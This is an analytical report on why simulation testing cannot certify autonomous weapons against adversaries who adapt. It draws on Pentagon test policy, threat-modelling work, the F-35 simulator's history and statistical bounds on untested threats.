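# Enemy adaptation and the limits of simulation in certifying autonomous weapons

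## Simulation credit and the objection from enemy adaptation

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Militaries test such weapons before approving them, increasingly in simulation, where a failed trial does not destroy an aircraft. But a simulation contains only the enemy equipment and behaviour that its builders put into it, and a real enemy can try something else. How much weight simulated results deserve in the decision to approve a weapon depends largely on how serious one judges this limitation to be.

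International forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The United States defines them by the human operator's role. Under the Pentagon's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the machine is, so some autonomous weapons are quite old. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, lists loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, along with missiles that home in on radars and the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. The definition may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CSIS, a Washington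 think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition should cover the whole software-run chain that leads to a strike.

The 2023 directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, with some exceptions, mostly for defensive systems that an operator supervises. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary studies a system and changes equipment or tactics to defeat it.

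### What a test simulation contains

One example is a small attack drone that its crew launches towards a district where they expect to find enemy missile launchers. The drone navigates by satellite, searches the ground with a camera, and uses software to sort objects in the images into launchers and everything else. When the software finds a launcher, the drone dives on it without anyone confirming the choice.

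A simulation for testing this drone needs a model of how the drone flies, how long its battery lasts and what its receiver and camera pick up. It also needs a model of the environment, including terrain, weather, light and how radio waves travel between hills and buildings. A third model covers the enemy's launchers, the equipment that protects them and the habits of the crews. Not all of this has to be software. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs realistic testing, also counts as simulation set-ups that connect real hardware or operators to a simulated battle.

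A simulation's threat list is the set of enemy systems, techniques and tactics it can represent. Any other enemy system, technique or tactic is an unmodeled threat. The list can be longer than an inventory of named equipment, because one jammer model with adjustable power represents a whole family of jammers, and simulated crews can combine tools in ways that no programmer wrote out. But if the radio model cannot represent a false satellite signal, no run will contain one.

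### How simulated results earn credit

Testers need evidence that a simulation is credible before they rely on it. They first verify it by checking that the program does what its designers specified. They then validate it by checking how closely it matches the real world for a stated use. For the drone, testers might fly the real aircraft towards a jammer on a test range, note the distance at which it loses the satellite signal, and repeat the flight in the simulation. If the distance is four kilometres on the range and nine in the simulation, the radio model is wrong. If the two distances agree, the testers try other heights and power levels, because one match proves little. The 2024 instruction also requires a statistical estimate of how uncertain the simulated results are.

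Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation may be used for a stated purpose. When a simulation helps to judge a weapon's effectiveness, the operational test agency of the armed service concerned makes that decision. The agency is independent of the weapon's developers and may not accredit the simulation until verification and validation are complete. Accreditation covers only the stated purpose, so a simulation accredited for low-altitude flights against one family of jammers is not accredited for high-altitude flights or for spoofing.

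Accredited results can then receive simulation credit, which is the weight they are allowed to carry, in place of live results, in a decision to approve a system. The nearest official term is "runs for record", which the Department of Defense applies to simulated results that decision-makers use in place of operational or live-fire test data. Credit ranges from none, for a simulation that only helps planners choose which live trials to fly, to a great deal, for one that replaces a live trial entirely. But under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, an assessment based exclusively on modeling or simulation does not count as the operational test that a major weapon must complete before full production.

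### Why testers want to give it

There are good reasons to give simulation generous credit. *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, compares the dozens of live-fire exercises that a new drone might need with the thousands of virtual trials that testers could run instead. Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin have unusual authority on this point because each served as the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the official who independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. This report calls the director's organisation the operational test office.

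Simulation also lets testers repeat a flight exactly, changing only the wind or the strength of the jamming, which no outdoor range allows. They can jam as much as they like, whereas regulations restrict the airspace and radio frequencies available to live trials. Some combat scenarios are too dangerous or too expensive to stage at all, which is why the F-35 fighter programme built its Joint Simulation Environment. Schmidt and colleagues cite a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that found physical testing might not even be possible for some new technologies.

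If developers revise the drone's code every few weeks, testers cannot repeat a full set of live trials each time, and refusing all simulated evidence would leave them knowing less about the drone. The Department of Defense directs testers to use automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" when they check that a software change has not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon also cut its operational test office heavily in 2025, leaving fewer people to oversee testing.

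### Jamming, spoofing and deception

Electronic warfare is the use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy, and defence against such use. It matters a good deal for autonomous weapons because they have to work out where they are and what they are looking at without human help.

Jamming means transmitting interference so that a receiver loses the signal it needs. Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground, and a modest transmitter nearby can overwhelm them. The drone's receiver at least detects the loss, so the drone can fall back on motion sensors, whose errors grow with time, or compare its camera picture with a stored map.

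Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. A spoofed drone detects no loss of signal. Its receiver keeps calculating a position, but the position is wrong by several kilometres, so the drone, otherwise working correctly, searches the wrong district.

Deception in the wider sense needn't involve radio. The enemy can build a plywood launcher with a heater inside, or drape a real launcher so that it resembles a lorry. The drone's sensors work properly, but its software misidentifies the object. The Pentagon directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure, alongside coding errors and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a drone that wrecks a plywood launcher has failed even if every component met its specification.

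### The objection stated

Suppose the simulation includes a jammer, a simple spoofer and the plywood decoy, and the drone hits a real launcher in 95 of every 100 simulated flights. The army buys the drone. A few weeks into a war, the enemy recovers a crashed one, experiments with its camera software, and discovers that the software relies heavily on the straight shadow of the launch tube. Launcher crews start hanging strips of cloth from the tube to break up the shadow. The simulation didn't include the cloth, so its 95 percent hit rate no longer predicts how often the drone will hit a launcher.

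The general argument runs as follows.

1. A simulation can present a weapon only with threats on its threat list.
2. The list contains only threats that the builders knew of or imagined.
3. An adaptive adversary chooses what to do after seeing the weapon, and will look for whatever defeats it, on the list or off it.
4. Therefore, success in simulation does not show that the weapon will succeed against that adversary.

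The first premise is close to true by definition. The second is nearly as safe, though software that searches for new enemy tactics can weaken it somewhat by finding some that the builders had not thought of. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that the enemy chooses a countermeasure after seeing the weapon and does not choose at random. Even if the testers have covered nine-tenths of the possible countermeasures, the drone may meet an untested one more than a tenth of the time, because an enemy who has watched it beat the tested ones has every reason to look for one among the rest.

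The third premise has limits, which restrict how far the argument applies. An enemy needs time, money and skill to observe the weapon, work out a countermeasure and get it to the troops. Some countermeasures are physically impossible, and others cost more than the launchers they would save. The directive allows for this because it covers only "realistic and practicable" countermeasures. An enemy may never adapt to a weapon that an army keeps secret and uses on a single night, but will almost certainly adapt to a drone that flies every day for a year.

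### The gap with no opponent behind it

Simulations also go wrong for reasons unrelated to an enemy. A real drone may run out of battery sooner than the simulated one because the model of its wing was inaccurate, or its camera software may do worse at dusk than expected because the simulated sunlight was too even. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, says that AI models in service will certainly meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Its simplest example is a model that mislabels an object because the training data included nothing of that kind.

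Older software is prone to the same thing. Wood recounts how six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific in February 2007 lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications at the international date line, without being attacked. The code apparently could not handle the jump in the date.

Testers can narrow this ordinary gap by measuring it. They fly the real drone at dusk, compare the results with the simulation and correct the simulated lighting, and the real light doesn't change in response. Validation is meant for this kind of gap and improves with effort. With an unmodeled threat, testers have nothing to compare. Even if the simulation matched the range trials to the last metre for every jammer on the list, they would learn nothing about the cloth from that match.

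The two problems overlap because an enemy can exploit an ordinary error. If the camera software is weak at dusk, this is a minor problem until the launcher crews notice and start moving only at dusk. Dusk then accounts for most of the real flights, though it accounted for only a small share of the simulated ones. Fixing ordinary errors therefore helps against an adaptive enemy by leaving fewer weaknesses to find, but it cannot establish that none remain.

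### How far the conclusion goes

The argument has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that simulation credit should be limited, because beyond a certain level of confidence the remaining doubt is about what the simulation leaves out, and more runs cannot reduce it. The strong form is that simulation shows nothing about war.

The strong form of the objection doesn't follow from its premises. They establish that success in simulation doesn't prove a drone will succeed against an adaptive adversary, but it can still be useful evidence. Enemies keep using old jammers, often for years, so a drone that copes with them is better than one that doesn't. Failure in simulation is more informative than success, because a drone that can't beat an accurately modeled jammer is unlikely to beat the real one, even if the enemy doesn't adapt. When a drone succeeds, the army still learns that the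 listed countermeasures probably won't be enough to stop it and that the enemy will have to find and pay for another.

Schmidt and colleagues accept a weak version of the objection. "No test fully anticipates a wily opponent," they write, and they conclude that designers should build weapons that can change quickly when an enemy does something new. They also call simulation "a powerful complement to live testing" but say it cannot fully replace real-world trials.

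Their reasons for that second judgement are mostly about the ordinary gap, though. They warn that a digital twin, a detailed software copy of a real system, can produce "rosy outcomes" if it is even slightly off, and they blame current technology and budgets for the fact that simulation cannot yet stand alone. They think the Pentagon will need live testing until confidence in the models improves dramatically. Better models might one day remove that limit, but not the one implied by the remark about the wily opponent. Because that remark covers every kind of test, it counts against live trials too. The paper never joins the two points into a single argument about credit, and its examples of failure don't settle the matter. According to the paper, one AI guidance system collapsed under jamming, a threat that any competent tester could have listed. That case supports more thorough testing but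 is little evidence about threats nobody foresaw.

Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Ghent University, reaches a similar position while defending weapons testing against its critics. Wood writes that testing military systems is "never really complete" because adversaries will keep looking for ways to undermine them, some of which make the weapons unpredictable. Wood sees this as a reason to look harder for faults and be open about them, and does not single out any kind of test.

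Pentagon policy already reflects part of the objection. Under the directive, a modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that applied to the earlier version. The approval therefore depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do, and in a simulation that forecast is the threat list.

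## How threats get into a test simulation

An enemy system reaches a threat list only after people have discovered it, studied it and paid for a model of it. Suppose the enemy in the drone example buys a new mobile radar to direct the anti-aircraft guns around its missile launchers. Intelligence agencies must first notice the radar and work out what it can do. Analysts then describe it in an official threat report, engineers build a model from that description and whatever else they can find, and specialists check the model before a test site installs it. Each stage can introduce small differences between the simulated radar and the real one.

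In the United States, much of this work passes through a unit that the operational test office (DOT&E) has run jointly with the Defense Intelligence Agency since 2000. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes the unit's work in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. The unit's analysts, engineers and modelers managed 130 intelligence analysis projects and, by DOT&E's count, improved 77 new and emerging threats and targets for use in tests.

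### Discovering and obtaining the radar

Ships, aircraft and satellites can record a radar's signal whenever it transmits within their range. Analysts can use the recordings to measure the signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them, and can see the antenna's size in photographs. They learn much less about the receiving side, such as how the radar's software distinguishes a small drone from a bird or how the radar responds to jamming. The recordings also contain only the signals the crew chose to transmit.

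A war-reserve mode is a setting or procedure that a military keeps out of use in peacetime so that opponents cannot record it and prepare for it. For instance, a radar might be able to work on twenty frequencies, but its crews use only six in exercises and switch to the other fourteen on the first night of a war. A simulation based on recordings of those exercises would contain a six-frequency radar, and a drone that had learned to avoid those six frequencies would fly straight into the real radar's coverage.

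When an enemy hides a radar mode, its crews get little practice with it and its engineers cannot test it in the open. The hardware also limits what an enemy can hide, because an antenna built for one band of frequencies works badly far outside that band. An analyst who knows the antenna can include the whole band in the model, so that testers can try frequencies nobody has recorded. This covers hidden frequencies reasonably well, but it helps less with hidden procedures, such as two radars taking turns to transmit so that neither stays on for long, because someone has to think of a procedure before testers can try it.

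The surest way to learn more is to get the radar itself. According to DOT&E, TETRA works with the Pentagon's Joint Foreign Materiel Program Office and gives intelligence agencies a ranked list of the foreign equipment that upcoming tests need. It drew up a top 50 for fiscal 2026 and worked on dozens of acquisitions during fiscal 2025. Testers can fly against the real equipment, or engineers can take it apart and build a physical or digital stand-in, called a surrogate. When TETRA cannot get the equipment, it supplies intelligence data about it instead.

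A captured radar settles many questions that recordings leave open, but it provides evidence about only one radar at one date. An export version may lack functions that the manufacturing country reserves for its own army. The crew may have wiped the software before abandoning the radar. Once the enemy knows about the loss, it has good reason to change the settings on its other radars. The hardware also doesn't show how the crew usually operated it.

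### From threat report to working model

The official threat report for a weapon programme is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, or VOLT. One of the intelligence services' production centres writes it, and testers use it to plan trials and decide which surrogates they need. DOT&E reports that in fiscal 2025 TETRA reviewed the VOLT for the US Missile Defense System and identified emerging threats, so that the VOLT would describe the conditions expected at several future dates. TETRA also checked the VOLT of an unnamed programme against new cyber threats and weaknesses that AI, 5G networks and cloud computing introduce.

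A VOLT therefore contains forecasts as well as known equipment. But if the new radar is missing from the VOLT, the people planning the drone's tests have no official reason to ask for a model of it. Forecasts also cover only a limited period. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2020 report, the F-35's original requirements called for an aircraft that could survive the threats expected up to 2025. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for combat in 2015, ten years before the end of that period.

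The simplest radar model plays back a fixed signal regardless of what the drone does. A closed-loop emulator reacts to the drone. It processes the simulated echo as the real radar would to determine whether it is a target, then points its beam accordingly. If the drone drops behind a hill, the emulator has to search for it again. If an aircraft jams the emulator, testers can see whether the emulator loses track of the aircraft and how long it takes to recover.

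In fiscal 2025 TETRA finished 10 radio-frequency models, 10 infrared or electro-optical ones (electro-optical sensors work like cameras), and more than 50 detailed closed-loop emulators that can represent electronic warfare. The builders combine secret intelligence with open sources and industry data. DOT&E also describes a way to connect the emulators to a simulated air-defence network, so that testers can find out whether jamming one radar helps the attackers or whether neighbouring radars take over.

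### Modeling equipment and modeling people

A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the drone, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the strength of the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance. If nothing else changes, doubling the range at which a radar can detect a given drone takes sixteen times the transmitted power. An analyst who knows roughly how big a truck-mounted radar's antenna is, and how much power the truck's generator can supply, can put an upper limit on its range without seeing the software. Better software can pick weaker echoes out of the noise, which makes the limit less firm, but it can't give a truck-mounted radar the range of one the size of a building.

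Physics places few limits on how the crew behaves. Suppose they have always left the radar on all night. After losing a launcher to a drone, they keep the radar off until a lookout hears an engine, transmit for twenty seconds and drive away. This change takes one order and no new equipment. Even a model that reproduces the transmitter perfectly will now mispredict how often the drone gets through. TETRA evaluates enemy tactics and procedures as well as equipment, but intelligence about tactics mostly describes what crews did before they met the weapon under test.

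Software falls somewhere between hardware and tactics. DOT&E notes that enemy systems increasingly use software-defined radars and radios, in which code controls much of what was fixed in the circuits of older sets. The antenna still limits what the radar can do, but within that limit the enemy can change the radar's signals about as easily as its own tactics.

To simulate even a simple countermeasure, testers have to represent both the equipment and the people using it. The US Army is preparing to test an autonomous transport vehicle that senses its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. TETRA worked on this with the Center for Countermeasures, a Pentagon test organisation, which found that it could imitate an enemy shining lasers at the vehicle to degrade its sensors. Testers can measure how much light blinds the lidar, but they have to guess where an enemy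 would wait and whether they would target the first vehicle or a later one.

AI makes enemy equipment less predictable. A conventional jammer looks up each signal it detects in a stored list and gives the programmed response. An AI-driven, or cognitive, jammer uses machine learning to classify unfamiliar signals and to choose or adjust its response. Some designs may keep learning in use, so two initially identical jammers could behave differently after a month at the front. To model one accurately, an engineer needs its learning software, its training data and some idea of the feedback it gets in the field, and a captured jammer may supply only part of this.

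TETRA is still developing models of such systems, partly because the United States has its own AI-driven electronic warfare equipment to test. In fiscal 2025 its researchers examined 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and produced 19 reports, on topics including how to build the models, create adaptive test environments, and handle equipment that learns while it operates. DOT&E does not say how many of these models are finished. The published results are mostly about method, so it would be premature to trust a simulation much more because it includes an AI-driven opponent.

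### Checking and installing the model

TETRA oversees the validation of surrogates such as the radar model. DOT&E says the aim is to assess the uncertainty in how well a surrogate matches the system that troops would meet in combat. In fiscal 2025 TETRA supported 14 validation efforts, including work for the F-35 and the B-21 bomber. If engineers have a captured radar, they can feed the same echoes to the radar and the model and see where the results differ. Otherwise they have to rely on intercepted signals and analysts' estimates, which may be the same material they used to build the model. If a war-reserve mode left no trace in that material, the comparison will not show that the model lacks it.

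Even a good threat model may lose accuracy at a test site if the site's equipment can't fully reproduce it. TETRA delivered 21 new emulator systems for installation in fiscal 2025, and nine of a related type. The F-35 programme had an equipment problem at the Florida laboratory that prepares the aircraft's mission data, the files that control how its sensors search and how they identify the radars they detect. Staff test the files by feeding simulated radar signals into F-35 equipment. Gilmore (2016), then the director of the operational test office, told the Senate that the laboratory lacked the signal generators it needed to prepare the aircraft for modern threats. The programme had received $45 million for the laboratory in fiscal 2013 but had not ordered the equipment in time, and Gilmore expected the upgrades no earlier than late 2019.

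By 2020, DOT&E reported, each of the laboratory's two test lines had eight high-fidelity signal channels, up from three, but the F-35 office's own analysis had recommended 16 to 20. Some of the equipment also could not pass signals to the sensors as they would arrive in the open air. When the laboratory began a new set of files in the summer of 2017, DOT&E expected a fully verified version to take 12 to 15 months, which is a long time if the enemy can adapt just by changing software.

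A single gap in intelligence can affect both an aircraft's mission data and the simulation used to test it. If analysts have missed fourteen of the radar's twenty frequencies, those fourteen may be absent from both the aircraft's files and the simulated radar. The simulated aircraft then identifies every radar it encounters, and the test produces an excellent result despite the gap.

Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the enemy's arsenal testers can represent. TETRA's main database describes more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment, and about 3,380 threats, including missiles, torpedoes and tanks. The ratio of the two numbers, about 59 percent, is not a coverage rate, because several entries may represent one well-known missile while another missile has none. The ratio also counts a plain gunnery target the same as a closed-loop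 emulator, and it leaves out threats that nobody has identified, such as an undiscovered radar.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The best-documented attempt to combine many such models is the Joint Simulation Environment. The F-35 programme originally relied on a simulator from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, but abandoned it in 2015 for one that government engineers would build. In *Joint Simulation Environment*, a briefing from the Navy's aviation command, Smith (2018) reported that testers could not run a significant share of the F-35's operational test points on open ranges. Smith added that using a simulator for scored tests required more simulated participants and more validation than anyone had attempted.

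Pilots sit in copies of the F-35 cockpit inside domes that display the view outside. Other pilots fly the enemy fighters from similar domes with generic controls, while software simulates the enemy's ground defences, the missiles and the terrain. In the official trials, the F-35 pilots all had operational experience with the aircraft, and the enemy pilots were current or former military aviators (DOT&E, 2024). Using human opponents partly solves the problem of behaviour, because they can try manoeuvres that no programmer wrote down. But they can use only the aircraft and missiles that the simulator provides, and the ground defences behave only as modelled.

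After the restart, the simulator was supposed to be ready by the end of 2017, but it was still unfinished in late 2020. According to DOT&E, the cockpits, terrain and digital threats were in place by then, but engineers had not finished fitting the models together, and problems kept arising from the way several of them interacted. Contract delays and pandemic travel restrictions had slowed the work further.

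Validation was another obstacle. DOT&E warned in the same report that without data from real flights, the simulator might misrepresent the F-35 and mislead the officials, troops and members of Congress who relied on it. DOT&E wanted testers to gather this data on outdoor ranges, using instrumented aircraft and emulators of modern air-defence radars. Such flights can reveal errors in the simulated F-35 and in how it responds to those emulators, but testers depend on intelligence to validate models of enemy systems that the ranges cannot represent.

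The F-35's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, almost six years after the original date. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023 recorded that the simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, including some in the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace and the models of threats and friendly forces. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds, judged that the testing would be adequate and let it proceed. Pilots completed all 64 trials that September. They defended against enemy aircraft in 11 and cruise missiles in 22, and in the other 31 they fought through enemy fighters and air defences to attack ground targets.

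These trials included modern enemy systems in realistic numbers, which the outdoor ranges could not offer. An aircraft that can handle one modern radar may still fail against a dozen that share information, and a test against one would never reveal that. DOT&E had called the simulator the only adequate place to evaluate the F-35 short of combat against a comparable power. The results contributed to the report that supported approval of full-rate production in March 2024. By then, Lockheed Martin had been building F-35s for nearly thirteen years, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024.

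DOT&E has been fairly open about the simulator's limits. The trials used an older version of the aircraft's software, which DOT&E accepted because later versions had added little by then. The simulated aircraft also never had the breakdowns and faults that had kept real ones out of the outdoor trials. In the redacted public version of its 2024 assessment, DOT&E urged the F-35 office and the armed services to budget for the better threat models the simulator needed. Schmidt and colleagues call the project "an essential achievement and a cautionary example", because it showed how hard it is to build a simulation that decision-makers can trust. All these criticisms concern things the builders knew were missing, late or inaccurate. Since a simulator's builders can list only the gaps they know about, a count of 65 recorded deficiencies doesn't show how many threats are missing from it altogether.

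Keeping the simulator up to date has been nearly as difficult as building it. A joint Air Force and Navy organisation now manages the simulated environment and the threat models, while the F-35 office is still responsible for the aircraft model. DOT&E reported that the plan in fiscal 2024 was to accredit the next aircraft model during fiscal 2026. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* put formal accreditation in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. A second site, at Nellis in Nevada, was to open with up to twelve F-35 cockpits and four F-22 cockpits, initially using the same F-35 model that pilots had used in the 2023 trials.

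In fiscal 2025, TETRA worked with the National Security Agency to increase intelligence support for the simulator. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for sustained investment in imitating enemy systems that use new technology, and says that simulations need continuous validation against physical test results.

The simulator also needs an up-to-date model of the F-35 itself, but the programme had only one more under contract beyond the release planned for the following year. DOT&E calls this "unacceptable" and wants the programme to pay for a new model with every release of combat software. Otherwise, even a simulator with current enemy radars would test them against a version of the F-35 that pilots no longer fly.

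## Why more simulation runs cannot cover missing threats

Suppose the drone's developers improve it until it hits a launcher in 10,000 simulated flights in a row. Another 10,000 hits would make the record look stronger, but they would add evidence only about threats the builders had already included, because every flight draws on the same threat list. Simple arithmetic shows that such evidence soon stops helping. The drone's numbers are illustrative.

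### Deriving the ceiling

Let *p* be the drone's success rate against everything on the threat list. Testers can't observe *p* directly, but 10,000 flights without a failure put a lower limit on it. If the drone failed in 0.03 percent of flights, the chance of such a record would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5 percent, and a higher failure rate would make the chance even smaller. Testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is at least 99.97 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* trials without a failure the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The rule works only if the flights are independent and contain the listed threats in the proportions that the drone will meet in war.

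Now let *q* be the share of wartime engagements in which the enemy uses something outside the threat list, and let *r* be the drone's success rate in those engagements. Its overall success rate is

(1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *r*

The simulated flights did not include any unlisted threats, so they did not measure *r*. If testers know nothing about *r* from other sources, they have to allow for the possibility that it is zero. The success rate they can guarantee is then only

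(1 − *q*) × *p*

With *q* at 10 percent, 10,000 clean flights guarantee 0.9 × 99.97 percent, or 89.97 percent. A million clean flights raise the lower limit on *p* to 99.9997 percent, but they raise the guarantee only to just under 90 percent. Further simulation runs cannot raise it past this 90 percent ceiling, because the remaining doubt concerns what the simulation leaves out.

The guarantee is a minimum, and the drone's true success rate could be close to 100 percent if it copes well with things nobody tested. If engineers had good reason to expect it to succeed in at least half of its engagements with unlisted threats, the guarantee would rise to about 95 percent. But that reason would have to come from outside the simulated flights, such as from an understanding of how the camera software recognises a launcher.

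Reliability engineers have used this formula for decades. In *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, Powell (2004) describes assumption coverage, an idea from his 1992 work, as the probability that a design's assumptions hold in the real system. He multiplies this by the probability that the system works when they hold, and notes that the coverage is an upper bound on dependability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest the same cautious approach of counting every violated assumption as a failure. For the drone, the assumption is that the enemy will use only threats on the list.

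The two factors in the formula represent different kinds of ignorance. Doubt about *p* is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Doubt about *q* and *r* comes from what the simulation leaves out. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer who keeps recording the planets' positions can estimate their likely locations more and more accurately. But if the observer's model lacks a third planet, refining those estimates does not add it. In that universe, the third planet will eventually become detectable because it pulls the other two off course. In a simulation, a missing planet has no such effect, because the simulated planets respond only to bodies that somebody programmed.

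### When the enemy chooses

So far *q* has been a fixed frequency, like the share of rainy days in a year. But an enemy tends to repeat what works, so a threat that defeats drones is likely to become more common.

Early in the war, perhaps one launcher crew in ten improvises something that the simulation lacked, such as hanging cloth from the launch tube. Their launchers survive while others are destroyed, so commanders order cloth for everyone, and *q* climbs to 80 percent. The drone still performs just as well against the listed threats, but its 10,000 clean flights now guarantee a success rate of only 0.2 × 99.97 percent, or just under 20 percent. The table gives the guarantee for other combinations.

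| Simulated flights without a failure | *q* = 0 | *q* = 10% | *q* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99% | 89.1% | 19.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 89.97% | 19.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9997% | 89.9997% | 19.9999% |

Going from 300 flights to a million adds at most about one percentage point, far less than the roughly 70 points lost when *q* rises from 10 to 80 percent.

An enemy can also trigger a rare fault often, as the launcher crews would by moving only at dusk. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. An enemy who could produce the right inputs at will might trigger such a fault on every flight.

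Against an opponent who can choose freely, an average over tactics is therefore the wrong thing to calculate. Let *T* be the set of all tactics open to the enemy, and *s*(*t*) the drone's success rate against tactic *t*. The success rate that the army can count on is

the minimum of *s*(*t*) over all *t* in *T*

If the drone succeeds 99 percent of the time against jamming, 97 percent against plywood decoys and 15 percent against cloth, the army can count on only 15 percent. Testing it against a hundred more tactics that it beats easily wouldn't raise that figure.

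The threat list contains only part of *T*, so even if testers find the drone's worst result across every listed tactic, its worst result across all of *T* may be lower and cannot be higher. Software that searches for strong enemy tactics may find a worse result than the testers did, but only among tactics the simulation can represent.

The minimum is sometimes too pessimistic, because the enemy may not know the best tactic or be able to use it everywhere. The enemy can afford cloth for every launcher. Suppose instead that the only unlisted countermeasure is an expensive shelter that defeats the drone completely, and that the enemy can afford shelters for only 30 percent of its launchers. The drone's guaranteed success rate is then just under 70 percent, provided the army hasn't overlooked a cheaper countermeasure. The army would learn more about the ceiling from intelligence on the enemy's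 factories than from another million simulated flights.

### Estimating what testers have not seen

Statisticians have ways to estimate how much a sample has missed, and testers might try to use them to find *q*. I. J. Good published the best-known method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught some animals and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet caught. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total number of animals caught.

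Suppose testers fly 200 trials and see six types of failure once each and others repeatedly. The estimated chance that the next trial will produce a type they haven't seen is 6 divided by 200, or about 3 percent. This is because six of the 200 trials contained a type of failure that was absent from the other 199. Any of those six would have surprised the testers if it had come last, so a new trial should surprise them at a rate of about six in 200.

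*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on generated inputs to find faults. The estimates were fairly accurate in tests on six open-source programs, which took more than eight months of fuzzing in total. But the method estimates only what remains undiscovered among the inputs that the fuzzer could eventually generate. A simulation generates only the threats on its list, so the 3 percent won't include failures that only an unlisted threat would cause.

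The estimate also depends on who does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a fuzzer's estimate reflects how often a machine finds a fault, which may have little to do with how often people encounter one. They propose using reports from beta testers, who resemble the eventual users. But an enemy, unlike most users, looks for inputs that cause failure, so even a perfect sample of last month's engagements may underestimate the chance of a surprise next month.

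The estimate, which they describe as a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulated population of 20 equally common bugs, 25 reports gave a mean estimate of 29.3 percent when the true figure averaged 27.7 percent. In individual samples of 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure only 53 percent of the time. An army that treated 3 percent as a firm limit would need an extra margin for sampling error, even if the enemy never adapted.

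*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) supplies such a margin. Its method lets testers recalculate an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure after every trial and stop when the limit is low enough. The repeated checking does not invalidate the limit. In a test on records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types, testers needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10 percent.

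The method requires the conditions of use to stay fixed or to differ from the test conditions in a known way. In the second case, testers weight each situation by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the tests, so situations that are rarer in testing than in use count for more. This ratio must stay below some fixed limit. Cloth on the launch tube never appeared in the tests, so its test frequency is zero and no weight can make up for its absence.

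Li and colleagues also explain that their guarantee works because the chance of meeting an undiscovered failure can only fall as testers discover more failures, so past trials put a limit on future risk. If that chance could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, they write, the problem would be "hopeless", because past trials would give no information about future ones. An adaptive enemy is less arbitrary than that because cost and time constrain its choices, but it can still raise the chance of a new failure after testing ends, which is enough to break the guarantee.

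*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate, which covers conditions testers have never seen, to those they have seen too few times to support a reliable claim. That would help an army notice that it had flown against a particular jammer only twice, but only if the army already knew about the jammer.

### Failure-free testing and prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini wrote mainly about a different limit, which is how much a record without failures can prove about a system that must almost never fail. They discuss a common requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, its chance of lasting another *t* hours is *t*₀ divided by (*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another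 thousand, and even odds of a billion more would require a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

A thousand computers, each running a simulation a thousand times faster than real time, would complete a billion hours of testing in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the software that judges each result can be trusted. Whether the simulation contains the right threats is a similar doubt, and more computing power doesn't reduce it.

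Their 1993 analysis also depends on test cases that are statistically representative of real use. They stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, so testers can't measure it in one environment and assume it holds in another. If the army's use of the drone leads the enemy to adapt, the drone's environment changes and the tests no longer represent real use.

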